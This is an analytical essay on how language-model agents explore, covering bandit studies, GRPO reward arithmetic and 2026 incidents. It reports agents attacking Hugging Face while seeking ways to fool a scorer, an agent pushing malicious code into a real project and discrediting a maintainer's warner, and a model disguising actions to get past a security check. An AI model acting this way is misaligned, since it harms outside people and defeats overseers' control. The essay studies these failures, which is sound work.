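Exploring other agents can also be harmless, as when a buyer asks several shops for a price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, message them, receive proposals and pay. Each customer's agent is instructed to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price, so it has a clear reason to compare several businesses.

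Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses in their search results, however many there were. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more businesses as the list grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most cases the models almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme in one test, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

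Taking the first acceptable offer isn't always a mistake. In a companion test of search order, the three businesses were identical, and if their proposals were too, waiting would not have helped. Other results suggest that the habit hurts customers when offers differ. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor proposal from one of them.

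Contacting more businesses didn't reliably help either, so the best policy may be to guess well about whom to ask. The market was also static, and agents had no repeated dealings to learn from. Still, most of them did little probing, even though they were dealing with strangers, asking took little effort, and their instructions gave them a reason to ask. This counts against the idea that language models favor untested partners simply because they are untested, at least for 2025 models in a shopping task.

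### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments directly measures optimistic probing. In some, the models had nothing to explore, and in others they had no hostile move available. The work on pricing agents came closest, since the agents faced real uncertainty and a rival that reacted, but nobody asked them how likely an untested price was to succeed before they tried it.

The shared-resource game could fill this gap with a few changes. A model would play it without knowing the payoffs, after several rounds in which it had only yielded. Before each move, the researchers would ask the model how likely the other side was to back down. They would also vary the number of rounds left, as in the horizon task. If the model pressed more often in long games than in short ones while giving the same odds, it would be exploring. If it pressed whenever it put the odds above 70%, it would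 be acting on its belief, and the researchers could check whether that belief was too optimistic.

Two further versions would narrow down the cause. In one, a program would show the model after every round what reward pressing the button would have given, so the model would have no reason to press it to learn. In the other, a machine with no interests would give the same rewards as the rival. If a model pressed the button more often with the machine than with the rival, bandit results would overstate how much it probes other agents.

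## Reinforcement learning and the exploration it leaves behind

An agent that threatens a rival early in an interaction may be testing an option it knows nothing about, or it may be repeating a move that earned reward in training, even though its prompt doesn't mention it. Researchers can't easily distinguish these explanations by experimenting on finished models, because the training is already over.

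Three different things are called exploration here. *Training-time exploration* is the variety in a model's actions while reinforcement learning is changing its weights, and it ends when training does. Training can also teach a model to explore in context, for example by rewarding its total score over many rounds, so that it learns to use the early rounds to gather information. Finally, training can leave behind a habit that looks like exploration. Suppose a model discovers during training that it can finish its work sooner by cancelling other agents' jobs on a shared machine. If it still does this after release, it is exploiting what it learned, although an observer might think it was trying something new.

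### How group-relative training explores

A common training method is *group-relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often 8 or 16, and a program scores each one. In the simplest case a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The algorithm then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

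The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes every word of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Most versions limit the size of each change, and many also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

The formula has no uncertainty bonus. A successful attempt gets the same advantage whether the model has used its method a thousand times or never before. The variety among attempts comes from random sampling, so in bandit terms this is random exploration. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, also point out that if five successful attempts in a group use one method and a sixth uses another, the common method gets five times as much total credit because the model sampled it more often.

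### One success in eight attempts

Suppose a model has to run a job on a shared machine that is full. In seven attempts it waits for a free slot and runs out of time, for a reward of 0. In the eighth it cancels another agent's job, takes the slot and gets a reward of 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38$$

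The one attempt that cancelled a job therefore pushes the weights seven times as hard as any attempt that waited. If a model made only one choice, between waiting and cancelling, and cancelled 12.5% of the time, this single group would raise that rate to about 20% with a step size of 0.1. Real training takes much smaller steps, spread over all the words of an attempt, but it takes many of them.

How much an unusual attempt gains or loses depends on how the usual ones did:

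| The seven usual attempts | The unusual attempt | Its advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All fail | Succeeds | +2.65 |
| Three succeed | Succeeds | +1.00 |
| All succeed | Succeeds | 0 |
| All fail | Fails | 0 |
| One succeeds | Fails | −0.38 |
| All succeed | Fails | −2.65 |

When the usual methods fail on a task, a model has a lot to gain and almost nothing to lose by trying something unusual. On an easy task, an unusual move risks a likely success for little gain. A model trained like this could therefore learn to use normal methods while they work and to try something drastic when they don't.

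Luck alone shouldn't produce a lasting habit, though. If cancelling works 10% of the time and waiting works 20%, some groups will still reward cancelling heavily, but the average update makes it less likely. A bad move that got lucky also comes up more often afterwards, so training has more chances to correct the mistake, but a good move with an unlucky start may become too rare to recover, as with the greedy rule in a bandit. Moves that reliably earn reward while leaving someone else worse off are the ones to worry about.

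### Costs to others

This calculation leaves out the other agent's lost work, so the attempt that cancels the job gets +2.65 whether the job was worthless or had been running for a week.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward helps only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.5 for cancelling someone's job, so that the attempt earns 0.5 and the others still earn 0. The standard deviation halves along with the reward, so the advantage is still +2.65. With a penalty of 1, all eight attempts earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Any penalty above 1 makes the advantage −2.65.

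A smaller penalty does matter when some of the usual attempts succeed. If three of them earn a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.5 cuts the advantage of cancelling from +1.00 to about +0.13. So a moderate penalty works best on tasks the model can already do honestly and has no effect on tasks where only the harmful move succeeds.

### Training on bandits

The 2024 tests gave developers a reason to train models directly on bandits, though this may not make them better explorers. Chen and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models for *When Greedy Wins* (ICLR 2026). The prompt showed each arm's count and average and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Training games lasted 50 rounds, and test games lasted 300.

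The researchers trained some models by imitation, on 32,000 examples of UCB's choices with the calculation written out. They trained others by reinforcement learning, using an older algorithm called PPO, with one of three rewards. The first was the reward from the bandit. The second was the chosen arm's true average, scaled from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best, which removes the randomness of individual rewards. The third was 1 if the model chose the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise.

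The table gives results for the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, in 64 games with five arms. The last column counts the games in which the agent never chose the best arm after round 150.

| Agent | Average reward | Chose best arm | Chose leading arm | Abandoned best arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 |
| Bandit reward | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 |
| Score for the arm's true average | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 4 |
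| Reward for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 |
| Imitation of UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 |

Training clearly worked by the usual measure. Chen and colleagues stress the last column, where every trained model did worse than the untrained one. This is a warning sign, but the counts are small. A difference of six games to none is unlikely to be chance, but six to UCB's three could easily be. The untrained model is also a poor standard for exploration. It chose the leading arm in only 65% of rounds, so it probably avoided abandoning the best arm by never settling on any arm.

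The written reasoning is better evidence of greediness. UCB's bonus depends on the logarithm of the total number of rounds, $t$, so it slowly grows for an arm that the agent leaves alone. One model rewarded for matching UCB ended up with a different formula, which appeared in 98% of its explanations:

$$\text{UCB: } Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}} \qquad\qquad \text{the model: } Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N_a+1)}{N_a}}$$

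$Q_a$ is the arm's average, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $C$ was 0.5. The model's bonus for an arm doesn't change until the agent pulls that arm again. Suppose one arm keeps averaging 1.0 and another averaged 0.3 over two early pulls. UCB pulls the second arm again at around round 150. Under the model's formula, the second arm's index stays at about 0.67, so the model never pulls it again.

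Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward. UCB picks the leading arm in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a student can collect most of the reward for imitation by always picking the leader. In the rounds where UCB explores, imitating it requires a calculation that is hard for a small model. Early in training, the model wrote the correct formula but got the arithmetic wrong. Later, when it departed from its own formula, it chose greedily more than 86% of the time.

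The greedier student earned slightly more reward than its teacher, even over 300 rounds, so its greediness did no harm on these bandits. Greediness would lose more reward in a longer game. Training on games of 50 rounds may have encouraged the student to commit early to one arm, but Chen and colleagues didn't vary the length of the training games.

Models trained to imitate UCB's written calculations followed it more closely on familiar bandits, but those trained only on win-or-lose rewards made systematic errors when given negative numbers. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from UCB's choices but did not improve when trained on the score for the arm's true average.

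### Knowing which arm to try

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, since reinforcement learning made their model explore more. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters over 50 rounds with ten arms. With written reasoning, the smallest model tried only 40% of the arms and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without it, all three tried about a quarter.

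The smallest model also tended to copy actions from its history. When the researchers filled that history with repetitions of one action, the model mostly chose that action again, regardless of its reward. The largest model mostly did not do this, but it still favoured the best action it had already tried.

The largest model often failed to explore even after applying the right rule correctly. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out UCB's calculation and then act on it. According to the breakdown in the 2026 version of their paper, it correctly identified the arm with the highest index in about 90% of rounds (the text gives 87%). It chose that arm in only 24% of those rounds, and in 64% it chose the best arm among those it had already tried. By the paper's definitions, these two choices differ only when the model has never tried the arm with the highest index, so in that 64% of rounds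 it passed over an untried arm that it had correctly identified.

This *knowing-doing gap* makes it harder to predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, because a model can write a sound argument for exploring and still exploit. It might also do the reverse, though there is no evidence of that in the experiment.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own reasoning and the bandit's rewards. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried 12% more of the arms. Its coverage had fallen after the first 10,000 updates and rose only later, so a shorter run would have made it seem that training reduces exploration. When the history contained only a few repetitions, the model copied the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70% before training. A model trained without written reasoning barely matched an untrained one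 that reasoned.

The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Before training, Gemma copied its own past actions and neglected most of the arms, so it could earn more reward by trying more of them. Qwen chose the leading arm less often than it should have and needed to choose it more often to earn more reward. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever increases reward on the training tasks, which can mean more or less exploration depending on the model's initial behaviour.

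A developer can also reward exploration directly. When Schmied and colleagues added 1 to the reward each time a model tried a new action during training, the share of arms that the smallest model tried rose from 50% to 70%. The bonus builds optimism about untried actions into the training reward, and the trained model keeps that optimism in later games that have no bonus. This is harmless in a bandit, but on a task with other agents the same bonus would reward the first threat as much as the first polite question.

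Making an agent try every arm at the start helped even more, and with this rule the largest model performed nearly as well as UCB without further training. Like the newer models in Harris and Slivkins's puzzles, it could use evidence when it didn't have to decide how to collect it.

### Rewarding an attempt for what it teaches

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to explore by changing what counts as the result of an attempt, rather than by adding a bonus. Its method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three tries at the same task. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, the task resets, and the agent tries again with its history and reflections in the prompt.

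Standard training scores each try separately, so a failed try earns nothing however much it reveals. LaMer also credits each try with the rewards of later ones:

$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n} g^{(m)}$$

Here $g^{(n)}$ is the reward from try $n$ itself, and the discount γ was normally 0.6. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds for a reward of 1, the last try gets a credit of 1, the second 0.6 and the first 0.36 (ignoring a further discount within each try). A first try that reveals where the mines are can therefore earn credit even if the agent hits one.

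Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its built-in thinking switched off. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, Minesweeper is a grid game with hidden mines, and Webshop simulates online shopping. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, which is related to GRPO and was the best of the four standard methods they tried.

| Task | Standard, first try | LaMer, first try | Standard, within three | LaMer, within three |
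| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

The standard agent gained little from its extra tries, while the LaMer agent gained between 13 and 30 points. The LaMer agent scored lower on the first try in Minesweeper and Webshop, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some immediate success for information. Its action sequences were more varied than the standard agent's but less so than the untrained model's.

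Results on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, give some evidence that the skill transfers. Both agents trained on four kinds of task. On two other kinds, LaMer succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the agent with standard training. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another.

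It is less certain how much of this is exploration. The LaMer agent practised learning from its own reflections, which alone could improve its second try, even if it never gathered information on purpose. In Minesweeper, keeping only the reflections and dropping the record of past tries raised success from 74.4% to 80.5%, so the reflections clearly matter. A version of the horizon task would help separate the two explanations. If the agent plays more safely when the prompt gives it only one try, then it explores for the sake of later tries when it has them.

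*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* argues on theoretical grounds that an agent trained only to maximise reward can still learn to explore if its tasks share a recurring structure, it can remember earlier rounds, and training can credit early actions for later rewards. LaMer meets all three conditions.

LaMer also trains the agent in environments that reset after each attempt, so a bad first try wastes only that try. Other agents don't reset, and a rival who is threatened in one encounter will remember it in the next. None of the LaMer tasks includes anyone who could be harmed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained this way would treat a first encounter with another agent as practice. It would be sensible to test this before using the method to train negotiators.

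### Loss of variety

Standard reinforcement learning doesn't even preserve the variety a model starts with. A typical sign is that the trained model succeeds more often on a single attempt, but the original model solves more problems when both get hundreds of attempts at each one.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, explain part of this with a calculation about group size. Let μ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and τ the chance that it succeeds by one particular rare method. The probability that a group of N attempts changes the weights without containing the rare method is

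$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The last two terms remove groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, since these produce no update. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the probability of an update that misses the rare method is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Groups of eight, a practical size, are the worst of the three because small groups often produce no update and large ones usually include the rare method. An update that misses the rare method can shift probability to the methods that were sampled, so the rare one can become less likely even while the model's overall success rate rises.

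The loss also spreads between tasks. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compares how many training questions a model solved at least once during a training run with how many the untrained model solved in the same number of attempts. The model in training was ahead at first, but the untrained model eventually solved more. On questions that neither had solved, the model in training also produced fewer different answers. It had earned no reward on those questions, so Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing came from the questions it had solved.

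If training on one set of questions can change how widely a model searches on others, a habit from programming tasks could plausibly affect how an agent deals with people or other agents. But in this case a loss of variety spread, and nobody has shown that a tendency to make risky moves spreads in the same way.

Developers often track the variety in a model's output through *entropy*, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next word. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run for a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) cautions that such a fall need not mean less exploration, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also becomes more certain. Jin and colleagues compare two models that each succeed half the time and have two ways to succeed and two ways to fail. The first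 uses its successful methods 49% and 1% of the time and its failing methods 25% each. The second uses its successful methods 25% each and its failing methods 49% and 1%. Their entropy is identical, but only the second regularly uses both successful methods.

GRPO has no built-in way to raise or lower entropy, as *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Sampling more randomly during training only delays the decline in entropy, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Researchers have therefore tried changing how training assigns credit. Plyusov and colleagues shrink the updates from groups of attempts that mostly succeed. With eight attempts per group, this raised the share of maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. *ExTra* (2026) adds a novelty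 bonus to correct attempts.

Song and colleagues added a UCB-style bonus to GRPO, so that an answer gets a larger reward the less often the model has given it before. The simple version helped during training but not reliably on new questions. They suspect that it kept sending the model back to answers already graded wrong. Retrying a bad option makes sense in a noisy bandit but not in mathematics. A better version gives a bonus for an answer seen fewer than four times and a penalty after that. Both versions depend on counts that the training program keeps. The finished model doesn't have those counts, so a bonus in training doesn't prove that the model will explore uncertain options in context.

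These remedies may also encourage unwanted probing. The method that Jin and colleagues propose gives extra credit to successful attempts to which the model assigned low probability. In the example of the shared machine, suppose that waiting was the predictable choice and cancelling a very surprising one. With the method at half strength, the advantage of cancelling rises from +2.65 to about +3.1. The formula rewards an original way of pushing someone aside just as it rewards an original proof, if the scoring program accepts both. Their experiments are on mathematics and question answering, where this hardly matters.

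### Does training matter more than the prompt?

The strongest reason to think so is that training involves far more attempts than testing. A tester who watches 200 attempts will probably miss a move that the model makes once in 10,000 attempts. A training run with 200,000 attempts would sample that move about 20 times, and if it worked when nothing else did, each success would strongly reinforce it. Schmied and colleagues went through about 3.8 million examples when training a small model on a simple game.

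Behaviour learned in training also lasts. An agent that discovers a harmful trick during a session loses it when the session ends, unless the scaffold saves it. If the trick is in the weights, every copy of the model can use it from the first move of every session. The agent doesn't need to be optimistic about untried actions to use it, because the trick already worked in training. This explanation of risky behaviour doesn't depend on curiosity, so it fits rather well with the bandit experiments, in which models often explored too little.

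Most rare moves, however, don't survive training. The same process that could lock in a harmful trick usually removes unusual behaviour, and a trick has to earn reward to survive. Developers choose the tasks and rewards, so they can look for such tricks in the training records and penalise them, although the arithmetic above shows that a small penalty may have no effect.

Training can't cover every situation either. An agent that is given unfamiliar tools at a new company, or that faces a rival unlike any it met in training, has to decide in context what to try. And if a developer trains agents as Jiang and colleagues did, the habit the agents learn is itself in-context exploration, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two matters more.

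The evidence on both sides comes mostly from small models that worked alone. The only opponents in these training experiments were programs that played noughts and crosses. Schmied and colleagues trained a small Gemma model against three of these programs, which it could hurt only by winning. Its average result against the program that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win is 1.

A harmful move that recurs across many sessions more likely comes from training, because in-context exploration starts afresh each session and would produce more varied moves. A single strange move with an unfamiliar tool is at least as likely to come from the prompt. Developers can check by running the same task on versions of the model saved before, during and after training. If the move becomes common during training and the finished model makes it at once, even on its last turn and without any earlier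 failure, it is a habit from training. If the model makes the move mainly when it has many turns left and stops once it has seen the result, it is exploring. Outsiders investigating a real incident rarely have the saved versions, but they can still vary the number of turns.

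## Agents that acted outside their task in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. These agents seem much bolder than the models in the bandit experiments, some of which went a hundred rounds without pressing a harmless button, but it is less clear that they were more curious or more optimistic.

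### The attack on Hugging Face

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on a shared board. About 700 of those joined the attack.

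The agents on the board soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaws. But after reading a paper about the benchmark, they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. They spent days looking for a way to fool this scorer, and many hoped that Hugging Face's systems would reveal how it worked. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

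| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these labels in detail. The same analysis found that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

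Seeking information to use later is exploration in the bandit sense, but the agents began this search too pessimistic about submitting the flag they already had. An agent could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that read transcripts. The agents had no easy way to correct the mistake, because submitting an answer ended the run before they could learn the result.

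Some agents treated the attack as promising without knowing why. The agent that became one of its main coordinators reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain something new. Another coordinator sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face and its own task, acknowledged that there probably wasn't one, and seemed to lose interest when they found nothing. An agent can pursue an unlikely lead like this while judging the odds accurately. One agent considered a risky experiment on the scorer, wrote that it had an under 5% chance of helping and an over 10% chance of ruining the agent's own task, and dropped the idea.

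Most of the 700 agents joined the attack after another agent had found a method that worked. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and over 90% took part afterwards. The size of the attack is therefore weak evidence of how many agents were willing to try something untested.

The agents were careful with their own runs. After one agent tried a risky experiment and never reported back, others posted warnings on the board against repeating it, and agents became much more cautious about similar experiments. They were rarely as careful with Hugging Face, which lost control of private database records and code. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent did refuse to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's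 owner because it considered this manipulation. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The board also changed what an agent could gain by exploring. Coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of budget, or that believed they could no longer pass, to run experiments that would probably end their runs. These agents gathered information for others that still had time to use it, so a risky move on an agent's last turn was not necessarily a habit from training. Any test based on the number of turns left has to count the whole group's turns.

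### Malicious code in a real project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task.

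| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos agent, so they don't represent 19 separate decisions to take a risk. According to AISI's technical report, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, the agent was looking for a route to its goal and apparently mistook a public software project for part of the challenge. It then tried to get malicious code into the project and invented people to vouch for it.

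The agent kept going after the plan started to fail. SC Media (2026) reports that an outsider warned the project's maintainer about the code, and the agent used a second account to discredit him. The agent may have given this setback too little weight, as an optimistic updater would. It may also have seen no better option, since a faulty prompt in several runs led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. Nobody asked the agent how likely it thought the plan was to work, so the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

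The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But two people who had nothing to do with the test had to spend time stopping it, and one of them had his honesty questioned in public, neither of which would have lowered the agent's score.

### A model that did not stop when blocked

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models stopped and went back to the user.

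In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the public benchmark's rules were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's rules and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that kept it from posting there. It already had its result, so it was trying to finish what it took to be the job rather than to gain information or a better score. This mainly harmed OpenAI, whose unpublished method became public, and other contestants later used the method in record-breaking entries.

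In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing and openly said so in its comments to the user. The model could reasonably expect solutions known to work to help, so the attempt required only indifference to whose they were, not unusual optimism.

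In one of the mildest cases, and the one closest to curiosity, the model found that a resource had disappeared and started looking around on other machines. It tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI could see no good reason for this behaviour.

### Twenty cautious attempts and then a probe

A long run can contain many probes even if the agent is conservative in every choice. Suppose an agent thinks each of five permitted methods has a 30% chance of working, and a forbidden route has a 2% chance. It always tries the option with the highest estimate, and halves its estimate for a method each time that method fails. It adds no bonus for uncertainty, and its 2% estimate may be accurate.

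After four failures, the agent's estimate for a permitted method falls to just under 1.9%. After 20 failures, the estimates for all five permitted methods are below 2%, so the agent takes the forbidden route on its 21st attempt. If that fails, its estimate for the forbidden route drops to 1%. The agent then tries each permitted method once more before returning to the forbidden route, which it takes on every sixth attempt from then on. A run of 200 attempts includes 30 tries of the forbidden route, while a run of 20 includes none.

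The bandit experiments seldom put models in this position, because there was nearly always a button that gave some reward. The closest case was the semantic bandit with negative rewards, which also made models explore more.

The example assumes that giving up is worth nothing and that taking the forbidden route carries no penalty. If the agent went back to its user once every estimate was below 5%, it would stop after 15 attempts. If it counted the harm to others as even 3% of the value of finishing the task, it would never take a route with a 2% chance of success. Small changes in how much an agent values stopping or other people's losses can therefore matter more than how optimistic it is.

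Running many agents adds to the effect. If each of 1,200 isolated agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into some outside system, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will, though on average only 1.2 of them do. This calculation treats the agents as independent, but copies of one model tend to try the same things, so in practice their successes and failures would cluster. When the agents can talk to each other, the rest can copy the first success within hours, as happened with Hugging Face. Agents can also build on each other's probes without a live channel. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

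### Other explanations

Persistence fits all three cases, but it is partly a description of what happened and doesn't explain why the agents persisted with forbidden routes instead of trying more permitted ones or giving up. OpenAI found one mundane reason. Its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and a model that has forgotten a prohibition isn't testing it. Training them to remember produced a model that behaved well for longer.

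Faulty tests also explain a good deal of this behavior. Impossible tasks started the search that led to Hugging Face, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, interviewed in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, sees an old problem of systems finding shortcuts to the goal they were given: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her point also applies to the semantic bandits, because a word like "attack" may deter a model in most settings but describes the assignment in a hacking challenge. Still, some of AISI's agents went too far even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, and the model that posted to GitHub had already succeeded at its task.

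An agent that believed nothing was real would also think harmful actions had no consequences. This explanation is most plausible for incidents at Anthropic in which three models got into the real systems of three organisations during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it also blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task. If the models were biased towards whatever reading let them continue, that is a kind of optimism, though about whether an action is harmless rather than whether it will succeed. AISI describes its own evidence on this question as mixed. The explanation is weakest for the Hugging Face incident, because many of the agents involved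 wrote that they were attacking an outside company's systems without permission.

The remaining possible explanation is habit from training, where agents would have become more likely to take a forbidden route if it had once earned reward. METR did not investigate this, but it reports two suggestive facts. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some situations, and OpenAI had seen agents using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. A habit is possible even though the agents greeted the July board with amazement. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several companies suggests something more stubborn than a quirk of one company's training. Training could still be the cause, because the companies could be rewarding persistence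 in similar ways.

Training seems the most likely source of the model's persistence, because OpenAI built it to work for long periods and earlier models gave up sooner. The faulty tests then caused the long series of failures. METR couldn't check this explanation by rerunning the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

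### What the counts cannot measure

These incidents don't show how often agents act outside their task in ordinary use. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs. According to Tarre, Anthropic found them in six of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, and both come from hacking tests run without the usual safeguards. METR has also listed 44 incidents across the major developers, but the list doesn't include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

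Nobody has fitted an uncertainty bonus or a pair of learning rates to these agents. That would require a record of the options each agent was considering, what it expected from each, and how often it had tried them. The transcripts contain some of this, but only where an agent happened to write it down. One agent, for example, weighed a 5% chance of helping against a 10% risk. OpenAI has replayed a few of its problem sessions to test new safeguards, and noted that the model doesn't always misbehave again. This method could also produce a measurement if researchers replayed each session many times from just before the forbidden step, asked the model for its odds, and varied its remaining budget.
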